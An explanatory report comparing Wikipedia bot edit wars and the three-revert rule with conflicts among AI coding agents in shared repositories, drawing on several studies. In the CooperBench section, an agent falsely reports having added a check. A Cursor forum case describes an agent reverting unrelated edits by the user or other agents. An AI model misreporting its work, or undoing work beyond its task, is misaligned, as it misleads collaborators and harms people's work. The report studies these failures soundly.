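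Tsvetkova and colleagues had limited their own conclusion in 2017. They wrote that bots maintaining language links largely determined their results, that Wikipedia had begun storing those links elsewhere in 2013, and that they believed the conflict had since ended. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a reply to the replication. It cites Geiger and Halfaker and accepts that reverts between bots rarely show a direct conflict of opinion, and that most are routine maintenance or reflect disagreements between the bots' owners. Yet in a chapter he wrote later that year, Yasseri repeated that pairs of bots reverted each other for years without anyone noticing, and didn't cite the replication. This did happen to at least one pair, but he didn't mention how unusual it was.

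A smaller follow-up from 2021, *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* by Newcomb and Mangane, examined four busy bots on English Wikipedia over three weeks in January 2019 and found no conflict between bots. Two of the four mostly reverted themselves as they updated lists. People often reverted AnomieBOT, which repairs references, but in 93% of those reverts on articles, they were removing a person's edit and undid the bot's edit along with it. The fourth, RonBot, malfunctioned and put many footballers who had a listed position into a category for players without one. Editors' reverts helped expose the error.

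However, Newcomb and Mangane counted only reverts made within 24 hours. Bots typically revert one another about a month apart, so the study could have missed a slow conflict completely.

These studies suggest a way to find conflicts between coding agents in a repository's history. A first search would look for two agents that reverse each other's changes to the same lines more than once within a short time. Someone would then have to read the results, because an agent's commit message is no more reliable than a bot's edit summary. A second search would look for one-sided damage, where an agent removes another's work from many files and never edits those files again.

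### Three real conflicts

Geiger and Halfaker also describe several genuine fights, which they classify using a distinction that the researchers Hinds and Bailey drew for human teams. A task conflict is about what to do, a process conflict is about how to do it, and a relationship conflict is personal. Two bot developers have a task conflict if they disagree about whether articles may contain images with no proper copyright justification. They have a process conflict if they agree that such images should go but disagree about what counts as a proper justification. If one developer gets angry and writes a bot to undo all of the other's edits, they have a relationship conflict. The edit history would show reverts in all three cases.

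**FrescoBot and Mathbot.** Mathbot maintained 54 index pages listing mathematicians and mathematical topics. It wrote each link in a long form that gives the article's title and then the text to display, even when the two were the same. FrescoBot shortened such links wherever it found them:

```
Mathbot:    [[Xenocrates | Xenocrates]]
FrescoBot:  [[Xenocrates]]
```

FrescoBot shortened the links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. Readers see the same thing either way. This lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 and produced 41 reverts. Then someone raised the problem on a discussion page, and the developer fixed it.

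Geiger and Halfaker classify this as a task conflict because the bots had opposing tasks. Their developers had no real disagreement about what the pages should look like. Whether there is a conflict therefore has to be judged separately for the bots and for their developers.

The counterpart in a repository would be two coding agents that format code differently, with one putting long function calls on a single line and the other splitting them up. The usual remedy is to run one automatic formatter on every change, with its settings kept in the repository, so that the agents' own habits no longer affect the result. Mathbot's history suggests this is worth doing even for trivial differences, because they can go unnoticed for years.

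Cyberbot II was meant to find references with dead web links and add links to copies saved in the Internet Archive. In July 2016, a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, restored the deleted text, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. On the article "Foreign relations of the Central African Republic", this produced 41 reverts in four days. Across 15 pages, the two bots reverted each other 396 times.

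Throughout, Cyberbot II's edit summaries still described its edits as "rescuing" sources. Several editors told its developer, who switched the bot off, fixed the bug, restarted it and posted a short explanation. Both developers had wanted the same thing, so a review of the bots' intended tasks would not have revealed the conflict, which came only from what one bot actually did.

**RussBot and Cydebot.** In August 2009, Wikipedia had two names for one category of video games, "Super NES games" and "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". The short name was official. The long name's page redirected to the short one, and RussBot used such redirects to move misfiled articles into the right category.

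Editors then decided to make the long name official. An administrator told Cydebot to move all the articles to that name but forgot to remove the redirect from it. Cydebot moved the articles, RussBot read the old redirect and moved them back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer, who watched the bot closely, noticed this, removed the redirect, and wrote to Cydebot's developer to suggest a change that would prevent a repeat.

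Geiger and Halfaker call this a process conflict, since both bots were trying to put articles in the official category but followed different procedures. The immediate cause was that the bots read the editors' decision from two places, and the administrator had updated only one of them. The same could easily happen to coding agents if, for example, a team changes a naming rule in one agent's instructions but leaves the old rule in another's.

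In another conflict involving Mathbot, the people did disagree. Its index pages linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a name. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, and other bots replaced them, but Mathbot restored them at its next update. When an editor complained, Mathbot's developer replied that mathematics editors used the index to coordinate their work and that the other bots should make an exception for it. The other side answered that a working list for editors didn't belong among the encyclopedia's articles.

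The argument moved from the developer's discussion page to the mathematics editors' page, and then to a separate discussion with an informal vote. It began as a task conflict, turned into a process conflict and became personal for some of those involved. After two months and 17,500 words, dozens of participants reached a compromise. The index pages among the articles would follow the guidelines, and Mathbot would maintain separate lists that included the disputed links in the part of the site reserved for editors' projects.

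Revert counts would have been a poor guide to how serious these conflicts were. AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II produced by far the most intense exchange, and one developer ended it by fixing a bug. The dispute over Mathbot's index took far more of people's time because the bots were carrying out two defensible policies, and fixing either program could not settle which policy was better.

Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and resolved every bot conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. This is encouraging, but the researchers would have found it harder to recognise a conflict that nobody had noticed, because there would have been no discussion of it to read.

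### Storing each language link once

Most of the reverts that started the debate came from language links, which take a reader from the English article on Japan, say, to the French one. Until 2013, every article stored its own list of these links in its text. Bolikowski (2009), in *Scale-free topology of the interlanguage links in Wikipedia*, counted about 89 million of them among 11.5 million articles. Wikipedia's software did nothing to keep the lists consistent, so bots filled in missing links by two rules:

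- If article A links to article B, add a link from B to A.
- If A links to B and B links to C, add a link from A to C.

A subject with articles in $n$ languages has $n(n-1)$ links in a complete set, which is 6 for three languages and 2,450 for fifty. If an editor renames one of those fifty articles, the lists in the other 49 are out of date and bots have to edit all of them. If another editor restores the old title, the bots have to edit all 49 again, and many of those edits will look like reverts.

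The rules could also spread mistakes. If somebody linked an article about river banks to one about financial banks in another language, the rules, applied literally, would eventually link every article on one subject to every article on the other. *Multilinguals and Wikipedia Editing* (2013) reports that the links did contain errors, even though both people and bots maintained them.

Wikidata, a shared database that opened in October 2012, replaced the separate lists with one record for each subject. The record lists the article's title in each language, and every edition takes its links from it. Renaming an article now requires one correction instead of 49. Hungarian Wikipedia was the first to connect, in January 2013, and all the editions had connected by March.

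The old lists were still in the articles and had to be removed. According to Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organisation that announced the change, a link in an article's own text took priority over the one from Wikidata, so an outdated local copy would have hidden a correct central record. The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that Hungarian editors were hesitating to remove the copies because bots that took no account of Wikidata might put the "missing" links back.

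Before English Wikipedia connected to Wikidata, its editors considered a plan to keep bots from restoring removed interwiki links. The Wikidata interwiki RFC, a proposal from early 2013, called for contacting bot operators in advance and, as a last resort, having administrators block any bot whose operator hadn't updated it. The proposal also opposed edits that only removed the old links, because they would add more than four million edits with no visible effect.

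Addbot eventually removed the links, with approval. Adam Shoreland of Wikimedia Deutschland programmed it to check whether an article had a Wikidata record and to remove only the links that the record already contained. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia. Geiger and Halfaker open their paper by describing this, in a mock news report, as the worst bot rampage in the encyclopedia's history, then explain that it went as planned and met no major objections.

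The clean-up distorts the yearly counts of reverts between bots on English articles:

| Year | Reverts between bots |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 13,512 |
| 2013 | 99,694 |
| 2016 | 13,245 |

Geiger and Halfaker don't explain why Addbot's own total for March is higher than their count for English articles in the whole of 2013, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Still, the peak came largely from the clean-up. Reverts were most frequent while a bot was removing the main cause of earlier reverts. Someone who saw only the counts might wrongly conclude that conflict between bots grew sevenfold and that Wikipedia then brought it under control.

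Wikidata may have reduced reverts between bots even though the totals for 2010 and 2016 are similar. It didn't change redirects, and redirect repair made up 45% of the reverts between bots on English articles over the whole period. On Chinese Wikipedia, where redirects accounted for only 9% and language links for 89%, reverts between bots fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. The 2013 figure includes the clean-up, so the size of the fall is misleading, but 196 is very few for an entire encyclopedia in a year. This is what one would expect if storing each link once had removed the cause. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that the same bots might have kept reverting one another inside Wikidata, and left that for others to investigate.

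Code repositories often contain the same kind of duplication. A project's database address may appear in five files, and an agent that changes it in only three leaves the next agent to guess which value is right. Keeping the address in one file that the rest of the program reads would prevent this. The move to Wikidata suggests two further precautions. The team should first update the instructions of any agent told to maintain the old copies, because otherwise the agent may put them back. It should then delete those copies, because one of them may still override the shared value.

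## How coding agents break and undo one another's work

The operators of Wikipedia's bots could usually trace a conflict to a bug or an outdated instruction. Two coding agents with reasonable goals can damage each other's work without any such fault, in ways that neither agent's principal could have foreseen. Public pull requests give some idea of how often agents' changes clash, but experiments are more useful for understanding why.

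### Clashes between pull requests

Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 GitHub repositories from December 2024 to July 2025 and found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's. Ten repositories accounted for 91.4% of the roughly 581,000 overlapping pairs. Only 0.5% of the pairs came from two different products, such as Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and all of those were in 122 repositories.

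The researchers tested how often overlapping changes clashed by having Git merge one pair of branches from each of 747 repositories. Of the 716 pairs they could test, Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of those from a single product (119 of 601) and 41.7% of those from two products (48 of 115). Of the conflicts in individual files, 58% came from two edits to the same passage, 27% from one agent changing a file that the other removed, and 15% from both agents creating a file with the same name but different contents.

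The same three researchers later withdrew the reading these figures seem to support, that agents from different companies get in each other's way twice as often as copies of one agent do. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) point out in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* that repositories where people use several products may differ from the rest in other ways, so the fair comparison is within a repository. In the 60 repositories with a testable pair of each kind, the mixed pair conflicted in 26 (43.3%) and the single-product pair in 17 (28.3%). If mixing products made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.078).

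Some products also conflict with copies of themselves more often than others do. These differences alone would predict a conflict rate of 37.4% for the mixed pairs, not far below the 41.7% observed. The data therefore don't show that mixing products is harmful in itself.

Conflicts are more clearly linked to the size of the changes. Subramanian and colleagues examined pairs of merged pull requests that had changed the same source file. They found conflicts in 10.3% of pairs with up to 1,000 changed lines and 34.3% of pairs with more than 20,000. *AgenticFlict* (2026), which studied whether individual agent pull requests still merge into their target branch, also found more conflicts among larger pull requests.

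### Conflicts between changes to different files

In 79 of the 167 conflicts from the merge test (47.3%), the two pull requests had not changed a single file in common. This sounds impossible, since Git combines changes to different files without help. It can happen when the branches started at different times:

1. On Monday, agent A starts a branch and edits `prices.py`.
2. On Wednesday, a developer merges another change to the same lines of `prices.py` into the main version.
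3. On Thursday, agent B starts a branch from the updated main version and edits only `menu.py`.

Each pull request lists one changed file, because the list covers only what the agent changed after starting its branch. But to merge the two branches, Git compares each with their latest common ancestor, which is Monday's version. B's branch includes Wednesday's change to `prices.py`, which affects the same lines A edited, so Git reports a conflict even though B never edited the file.

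Subramanian and colleagues checked this explanation by copying each pull request's own edits onto the common ancestor and merging again. They were able to do this for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 merged cleanly.

In the example, A's real conflict is with Wednesday's change, and A would have run into it without B. The researchers could not tell how many of the 79 conflicts were like this, because their data didn't include the main version at the time. Some of the apparent clashes between agents were therefore probably caused only by out-of-date branches. The reverts between Xqbot and DarknessBot on Wikipedia were similarly misleading, because the changes that mattered came from the editors who kept renaming the article.

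Lists of changed files are also a poor way to predict conflicts. When the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, only the names of the files in each pull request, it predicted just 2 of the 79 conflicts. Trying the merge shows definitively whether two pull requests conflict and typically takes 0.02 seconds, so a project can test every pair.

When two conflicting pull requests were both merged into the main version, the later one often prevailed. Subramanian and colleagues traced 1,469 disputed passages to the project's final text, which exactly matched the later pull request in 49.6% of cases and the earlier one in 28.4%. A match with the later version doesn't always mean that work was lost, since that version may already have done what the earlier one was meant to do.

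### Two requirements for the same code

Researchers can rarely tell from field data what each agent was trying to do. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces ParallACT, a set of 155 tasks based on 11 open-source projects. The tasks simulate two developers who each send an agent into the same repository without consulting each other. In each task, each agent gets its own requirement, and a run succeeds only if the final code meets both.

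The researchers call 85 of the tasks contradictory, although one program can always satisfy both requirements. The difficulty is that both agents have to change the same code. Suppose a program sorts names with `sorted(names)`. One developer wants it to ignore capital letters, and the other wants an option for descending order:

```
agent A:  sorted(names, key=str.lower)
agent B:  sorted(names, reverse=descending)
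joint:    sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)
```

A's line and B's line each satisfy one developer, but Git can't combine them. Someone has to write the joint line.

The other 70 tasks are complementary, meaning the two pieces of code have to fit together. In one of these, based on the security scanner Vuls, agent A had to make the program recognise a type of network switch, and agent B had to make it choose the right software labels for any device it recognised. B didn't know about A and wrote its own code for recognising the switch, which clashed with A's. In runs where each agent knew that another was working, the combined code passed.

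The researchers discarded any task that the agents could pass without coordinating, so the scores measure how agents handle tasks that require coordination, not how common such tasks are. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the tasks. When agents worked in parallel, the researchers tried three ways of combining the results: applying both sets of edits, merging with Git, and using a small model trained to resolve merge conflicts. A run counted as a success if any of the three worked.

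The table gives the results for Opus 4.8. Cost is the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), weighted roughly by price and divided by the same figure for a single agent.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: passed | Cost | Complementary: passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent delegating to two others | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
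| One hand-off: A finishes, then B starts | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Four alternating turns: A, B, A, B | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| In parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| In parallel, free messaging | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| In parallel, messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| In parallel, messaging and knowing the other's requirement | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

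On contradictory tasks, success fell from 62% with one agent to 16% with two agents unaware of each other. A single hand-off raised it to 54% and used almost the same number of tokens as working in parallel. Extra turns used many more tokens and didn't clearly help.

Mediratta and colleagues also ran all 155 tasks with three models that anyone can download: Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. The models averaged 60% on contradictory tasks with one agent, 19% with two unaware agents and 60% after a hand-off.

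The 16% probably understates how well parallel work could do. The model that resolved merge conflicts had only about half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A real team could give the conflict to a full coding agent, which would be in much the same position as the second agent in a hand-off. The researchers didn't test this, but a result nearer to 54% seems plausible. The team would still have to notice the conflict and pay for the extra work.

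### Failures of skill and failures of coordination

A run can fail because the agents can't write the code or because they can't make it fit together. To separate these causes, Mediratta and colleagues repeated the contradictory tasks and let each agent run the tests for its own requirements while it worked. One Opus 4.8 agent with both requirements and both sets of tests passed 98% of the tasks. When two agents worked in parallel, each met its own requirement 98% of the time, but their combined code passed only 38% of the tasks. Nearly all of the remaining failures came from poor coordination.

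Without the tests, both kinds of failure were common. When one agent had both requirements, 92% of the failures came from a lack of skill, such as putting the logic in the wrong function. When agents worked in parallel on contradictory tasks, in 58% of the failures each agent's code worked alone, but no way of combining the two worked. In the other 42%, at least one agent had not met its own requirement.

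On contradictory tasks, 98% of coordination failures produced a merge conflict, which made them easy to see. But in 53% of failures on complementary tasks, the code merged without a conflict and then broke because the two halves used different names, inputs or forms of data.

Better programming ability would prevent many of the failures caused by weak programming. It probably wouldn't be enough to prevent the coordination failures, because agents that could each write their half of a task almost perfectly still failed most of the time when they worked together.

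### Seeing the edit history led to more overwriting

The setups where agents took turns come closest to an edit war, because each agent edited the files the other had just left. In some runs the agent saw only the current files, and in others it could also read Git's record of earlier changes. Agents with access to the record preserved less of each other's work, although Mediratta and colleagues had expected them to preserve more.

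They counted an overwrite when one agent removed at least half of the lines the other had just added. They counted work as redone when one agent removed at least three of the other's lines and the other put them back on its next turn.

| | Current files only | With edit history |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-offs with an overwrite | 15% | 30% |
| Alternating runs with redone work | 15% | 39% |

The transcripts suggest a reason. An agent that could read the history often saw that the other agent's edit didn't meet its own requirement and replaced it as a failed attempt at the same task. In the sorting example, agent B would see that A had recently added `key=str.lower`, notice that this doesn't sort in descending order, and rewrite the line. An agent without the history was more likely to treat the same code as existing behaviour and add to it.

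The history also made it easier to restore old work. When agents had the history, they used Git's commands to restore earlier versions in 31% of the runs with redone work, compared with 7% when they didn't.

Overwriting was associated with worse results. The first agent's requirement passed in 37% of runs after a hand-off with an overwrite, compared with 73% otherwise. Both requirements passed in 26% of runs after an overwrite, compared with 55% otherwise. The tasks may explain part of this difference, since overwriting was much more common on contradictory tasks (23% of hand-offs) than on complementary ones (5%).

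Yet the history didn't clearly lower the final scores. With four alternating turns, Opus 4.8 passed two fewer of the 50 contradictory tasks with the history than without it, and two more of the 35 complementary ones. The downloadable models did somewhat worse with the history on contradictory hand-offs, scoring 53% compared with 60% without it. The agents may therefore have wasted effort on much of the extra undoing and repaired it in later turns. The measures also count exact lines of text, so an agent that reworded the other's code without changing what it does would still count as overwriting it.

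Redone work involves two reverts, one to remove the lines and one to restore them. Nearly half of the edit wars that Chhabra and colleagues extracted from Wikipedia also had only two reverts. ParallACT's runs ended after four turns, so we can't tell whether the agents would have kept reverting each other.

Agents should still be able to see a repository's history. The instructions told each agent that another had worked there before it and pointed it to that history, but didn't mention that the other agent had a different requirement. A record of who asked for each change, and why, might stop an agent from treating another's change as a botched attempt at its own task. Nobody has tested this in ParallACT, but the experiment would require few resources.

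### What agents gained from talking to each other

Telling agents that another agent was at work made little difference. Opus 4.8's score rose from 16% to 26% on contradictory tasks and from 57% to 60% on complementary ones, but either change could easily be due to chance. The downloadable models stayed at 19% on contradictory tasks.

Messaging helped a little but increased the cost. In the best arrangement for Opus 4.8, each agent had an inbox and instructions to exchange plans with the other at set checkpoints. The pair passed 32% of the contradictory tasks at 2.23 times the cost of a single agent, and 77% of the complementary tasks at 1.39 times the cost. The 32% pass rate was twice that of unaware agents but about half that of a single agent.

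In the Opus 4.8 runs where neither agent knew the other's requirement, 88% of conversations on contradictory tasks dealt with the code that both agents had to change, and 59% reached a concrete agreement about names, inputs or who would edit what. But 61% of the runs that reached an agreement still ended in a merge conflict. Sometimes both agents wrote the agreed design into the same function with slightly different variable names or quotation marks. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code.

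Another problem was that agents checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. As a result, about a third of messages went unread, and recipients saw fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

Late reading can't be the whole explanation. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) put every message straight into the recipient's next prompt, and messaging still didn't raise success. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. Each gives two agents different features to add to the same code, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features to make sure they were compatible. The agents worked in separate copies of the repository and knew they were teammates.

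Khatua and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two Qwen3 models. Pairs of GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. For most of the models, messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts, but the combined code failed about as often as it did without messaging.

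This seems to happen because agents can agree on where each will work without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Plans helped agents divide up where to work. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent opened with a plan, compared with 51.5% of other runs.

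The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the underlying cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| An agent ignored what the other had clearly told it | 42% |
| An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
| The agents communicated badly, for example by leaving a question unanswered | 26% |

One agent promised to add a check at specific lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner was working in a separate copy of the code and could not verify the report.

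On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If every feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, about 57% of three-agent runs and 47% of four-agent runs would pass. The actual rates were lower, so the agents probably interfered with one another more as the group grew, although 46 tasks is a small sample.

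In ParallACT, parallel agents improved by far the most when each one was given the other's requirement along with the message channel. Opus 4.8 then passed 56% of the contradictory tasks, nearly as many as a single agent, but at 2.74 times the cost. In 85% of those conversations, the agents decided which of them would own the disputed code. Runs with an owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. The comparison wasn't controlled, and agreeing on an owner may be easier on easier tasks. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew.

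Agents that followed Wikipedia's model would have to work out each other's aims for themselves. In a repository, those aims are usually written down before work begins, because a developer has to give the agent a request. Sharing these requests may help more than giving agents another way to chat, at least where the developers don't need to keep them private.

### Changes that merge and then fail

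Unlike merge conflicts, semantic conflicts can enter the main version unnoticed. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example from a price database. One agent speeds up a program by keeping copies of recent prices, and makes the existing update function discard the old copy whenever it changes a price. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each change works alone and Git merges them, but the program still shows a price of 100 after the real one has fallen to 80, because the new function doesn't discard the old copy.

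To measure such failures, the researchers ran the same tests on each change alone and on the two together. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the tests that fail with each change alone, and $F_{AB}$ those that fail with both, then

$$\text{interference} = |F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|,$$

which is the number of tests that fail only after the merge. If a change breaks a test by itself, that failure doesn't count.

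They first looked for interference in ordinary work. They took 417 pairs of related tasks from the history of Django, a widely used framework for building websites, and had agents write new solutions separately. Only one of the 834 runs showed interference.

An earlier version of the analysis found much more conflict. Agents had sometimes edited the test files, and the researchers had run more tests on the merged code than on the separate changes, so some existing failures looked new. Most of the apparent conflict turned out not to be real when somebody checked what had happened, as was also the case with Wikipedia's bots.

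One in 834 is reassuring, but the sample left out many of the cases likely to cause trouble. The tasks came from pull requests that Django's developers had already reviewed and merged, and the researchers kept only pairs whose original versions combined cleanly. In one batch, about 36% of the candidate pairs failed that check. We can learn little from this result about what happens before review, when agents are still working side by side.

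Xia and colleagues then constructed tasks that were almost certain to fail. They took 12 small functions from Django and had a script rename each one, add a required input or change the form of its result. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the old version of the function. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%), even though Git had merged the changes without reporting a conflict. This shows that the failure can happen without Git catching it, but not that it's common.

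A short message describing the change rescued 89 of the 108 runs (82%). Messaging worked far less well on ParallACT's contradictory tasks, probably because both agents were still deciding what to write, so a message could be out of date or its sender could fail to follow through. Here the change was already complete, and the agent only had to adapt to it. The success of hand-offs supports this explanation, since the second agent works from finished code. An agent may benefit more from a short notice of what has just changed than from a long discussion of what each agent intends to do.

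OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer and more capable models than any in these experiments, so the absolute scores, particularly those from *CooperBench*, are probably too low for current agents. Agents' messages to each other already show signs of improvement. Khatua and colleagues found many messages vague or inaccurate, whereas the Opus 4.8 agents in ParallACT mostly kept to the point. New tests are needed to determine whether newer models also close the performance gap between one agent and two.

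### Reverts between agents in deployed repositories

Nobody appears to have published a record of a long revert war between coding agents in a deployed repository. The nearest evidence comes from pull requests that refer to earlier ones. According to *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026), when one agent's pull request referred to another's, it was fixing the earlier one in 46% of cases and reverting it in 11%.

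These are shares of the references, not of all agents' pull requests, so they don't show how often agents revert each other. They also don't show whether the other side responded, and a single revert is not an edit war. If an agent undoes work without mentioning it, the count misses that change.

Other evidence suggests that constant undoing is unusual. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab in which code written by agents was changed less often afterward than code written by people, though the changes were more often corrections. If agents were regularly removing and restoring each other's work, their code should have changed more often than people's.

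Still, researchers have hardly begun to look. The large collections of pull requests date mainly from 2025, when few projects used several coding agent products, and they leave out companies' private repositories. Studies of merge conflicts examine pull requests in pairs, so they would miss a sequence of reverts.

*Relic* (2026), a paper on organising groups of agents, mentions an incident reported by the AI company Prime Intellect. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, noticed unexpected changes in shared code and suspected that agents working under it had interfered. It then gave its research advisors read-only instructions.

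The other case is closer to an edit war. In a bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, *Agent trying to do git diff/git status at the end of each task*, a user described an agent running GPT-5.2 that inspected the repository's changes whenever it finished a task. It took edits by the user or another agent for mistakes and tried to revert them, even when they were unrelated to its work. This is a single complaint, but the error resembles the one in ParallACT, where agents mistook someone else's work for a failed attempt at their own. The user's agents were sharing one folder, and separate worktrees would have kept this agent from seeing another's unfinished edits.

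## The three-revert rule and limits on repeated undoing

ParallACT's agents stopped undoing each other's work after four turns because the researchers ended the run. Wikipedia's editors had no such cut-off, so in 2004 they adopted the three-revert rule, which bars an editor from making more than three reverts on a page within 24 hours. Administrators can block anyone who breaks it. Applying the rule takes little more than counting, so it looks like the easiest of Wikipedia's rules to build into a code repository.

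### From a guideline to a binding rule

In the spring of 2004, stopping at three reverts a day was only a guideline. Administrators could block people for simple vandalism but had no general authority to block a regular contributor for edit warring. Arbitrators, who ruled on serious disputes, could set limits for individual editors. According to Wikipedia's site news page *March 14, 2004* (2004), they put an editor called Wik on three months' probation, with a 24-hour ban for reverting the same page more than three times in a day. Wik broke the limit several times, as The Signpost's *Block wars* (2005) recounts, and a second case ended in a one-week ban that May.

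Wikipedia's editors also tried a faster procedure for 30 days. When somebody broke the guideline, other editors could start a "quickpoll" on whether to ban that person for 24 hours. Editors reviewed the trial in April on Wikipedia's quickpolls talk page (2004), and many of their comments were complaints. People voted for whoever they liked or agreed with, so two editors could break the same limit and only one would get a ban. One commenter thought the polls took up more of the community's time than the bad behaviour they were meant to stop.

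Several people wanted the limit to be absolute. One suggested that the ban should double with each offence, and another wanted a computer to make the decision. Others objected that a fixed limit would apply regardless of the reasons for the reverts, and that the real troublemakers would learn to stay within it.

In November 2004 the limit became a binding rule that administrators could enforce without a vote. Editors soon disagreed about how literally to read it. In February 2005 an administrator blocked both sides of an edit war over the article "Race", and one of them, a long-standing editor, questioned the rule on a mailing list. The Signpost's *Three-revert rule enforcement practices debated* reported that much of the argument was about whether three reverts of different passages should count together. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wanted a fairly literal reading because it kept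 enforcement simple. He admitted that a mechanical rule had bad side effects but still thought it "necessary and useful".

The question came up again within weeks. According to The Signpost's *Block war and desysoping* (2005), two editors each reverted "History of Russia" three times on the same day. One of them, an administrator known as 172, had also reverted something different the day before. Another administrator counted that as a fourth revert and blocked 172, who removed the block himself about two hours later.

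### What counts as a revert

172's argument fails under the present wording of Wikipedia's edit warring policy: "An editor must not perform more than three reverts on a single page" in 24 hours, "whether involving the same or different material". Someone who removes one paragraph twice and another paragraph twice has therefore made four reverts. Several reverting edits count as one if nobody else edits in between.

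Under the three-revert rule, a revert is any edit that wholly or partly undoes other people's actions, whether with a button or by hand. This definition is much broader than that of an identity revert, and someone has to judge whether a rewritten sentence partly undoes another person's work. Wikipedia does not detect breaches automatically, so administrators usually learn of them when another editor reports them.

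Some reverts don't count toward the limit. Editors may undo their own edits as often as they like, and may keep removing obvious vandalism, clear copyright violations, unambiguous spam, poorly sourced contentious claims about living people, and edits that banned users make in breach of their bans. Anyone relying on an exemption should explain it. People often misapply the exemptions, and Wikipedia's *Tip of the day/July 8* warns that many editors mistake ordinary edits for vandalism.

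A first breach usually brings a 24-hour block. If the breach was a mistake, the editor can undo the last revert, and administrators may then decide not to block.

Some disputed subjects have a one-revert rule, which forbids more than one revert in a day instead of more than three. The community can impose this rule, as can administrators under special procedures and the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that gives binding rulings on serious conduct disputes. The rule can apply to a page or a particular editor, and the period is sometimes a week or a month instead of a day. A zero-revert rule forbids an editor to revert at all. According to Wikipedia's editing restrictions page, blocks for breaking these limits generally start at 24 hours and may get longer.

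### Who wins when everyone obeys the rule

Suppose that editor A adds a paragraph and editor B wants it gone. Neither gives way, and both stay within the limit:

```
A adds the paragraph      (not a revert)
B removes it              B has made 1
A restores it             A has made 1
B removes it              B has made 2
A restores it             A has made 2
B removes it              B has made 3
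A restores it             A has made 3
```

B can't remove the paragraph again that day without breaking the rule, so it stays, and A wins by having moved first. If A had begun by replacing somebody's sentence instead of adding a new one, an administrator might count that edit as a partial revert. A would then run out of reverts first, and B's version would stand. Either way, the result doesn't depend on which version is better.

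Lowering the limit shortens the exchange without changing who wins, but adding people does change who wins. The table assumes that everyone uses all their reverts and that nobody breaks the rule.

| For the text | Against it | Limit per person | Reverts before one side runs out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Text stays |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Text stays |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Text goes |
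| 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | Text stays |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 | Text goes |

Under the three-revert rule, disputed text survives if it has at least as many defenders as opponents. The rule turns a test of endurance into something like a vote among the people watching the page. Under Wikipedia's policy, an editor who thinks another revert is necessary should leave it to someone else, because a second person independently reaching the same conclusion is evidence of consensus. This reasoning fails if the first editor asked the second for help.

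People fight for versions that others wrote. In 83% of the reverts that Chhabra and colleagues found in controversial articles, the editor restored a version that someone else had saved. Many of these reverts probably repaired vandalism, so the figure doesn't show how common organised groups are. But a group can make many reverts without breaking the rule. In the long edit war over the article on Atatürk, 20 accounts made 105 reverts. At three each per day, they could have made 120 in two days within the rule.

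### Slow edit wars and extra accounts

Taken literally, the rule also lets one person revert the same page three times every day. But the policy usually treats a fourth revert just outside the 24 hours as edit warring, and administrators can block people who make fewer than four reverts. Wikipedia's tip of the day compares the rule to an electric fence and says it is "not an entitlement".

The three-revert rule had its own page until 2009, when editors merged it into the general policy on edit warring after a long discussion (Dank, 2009, *Discussion Report and Miscellaneous Articulations*). One editor called the merger overdue because the general principle should come before the single example with a fixed number. Editors in 2004 had wanted a number so that nobody would have to judge each case, but a number alone is easy to work around, so by 2009 editors were using judgement again.

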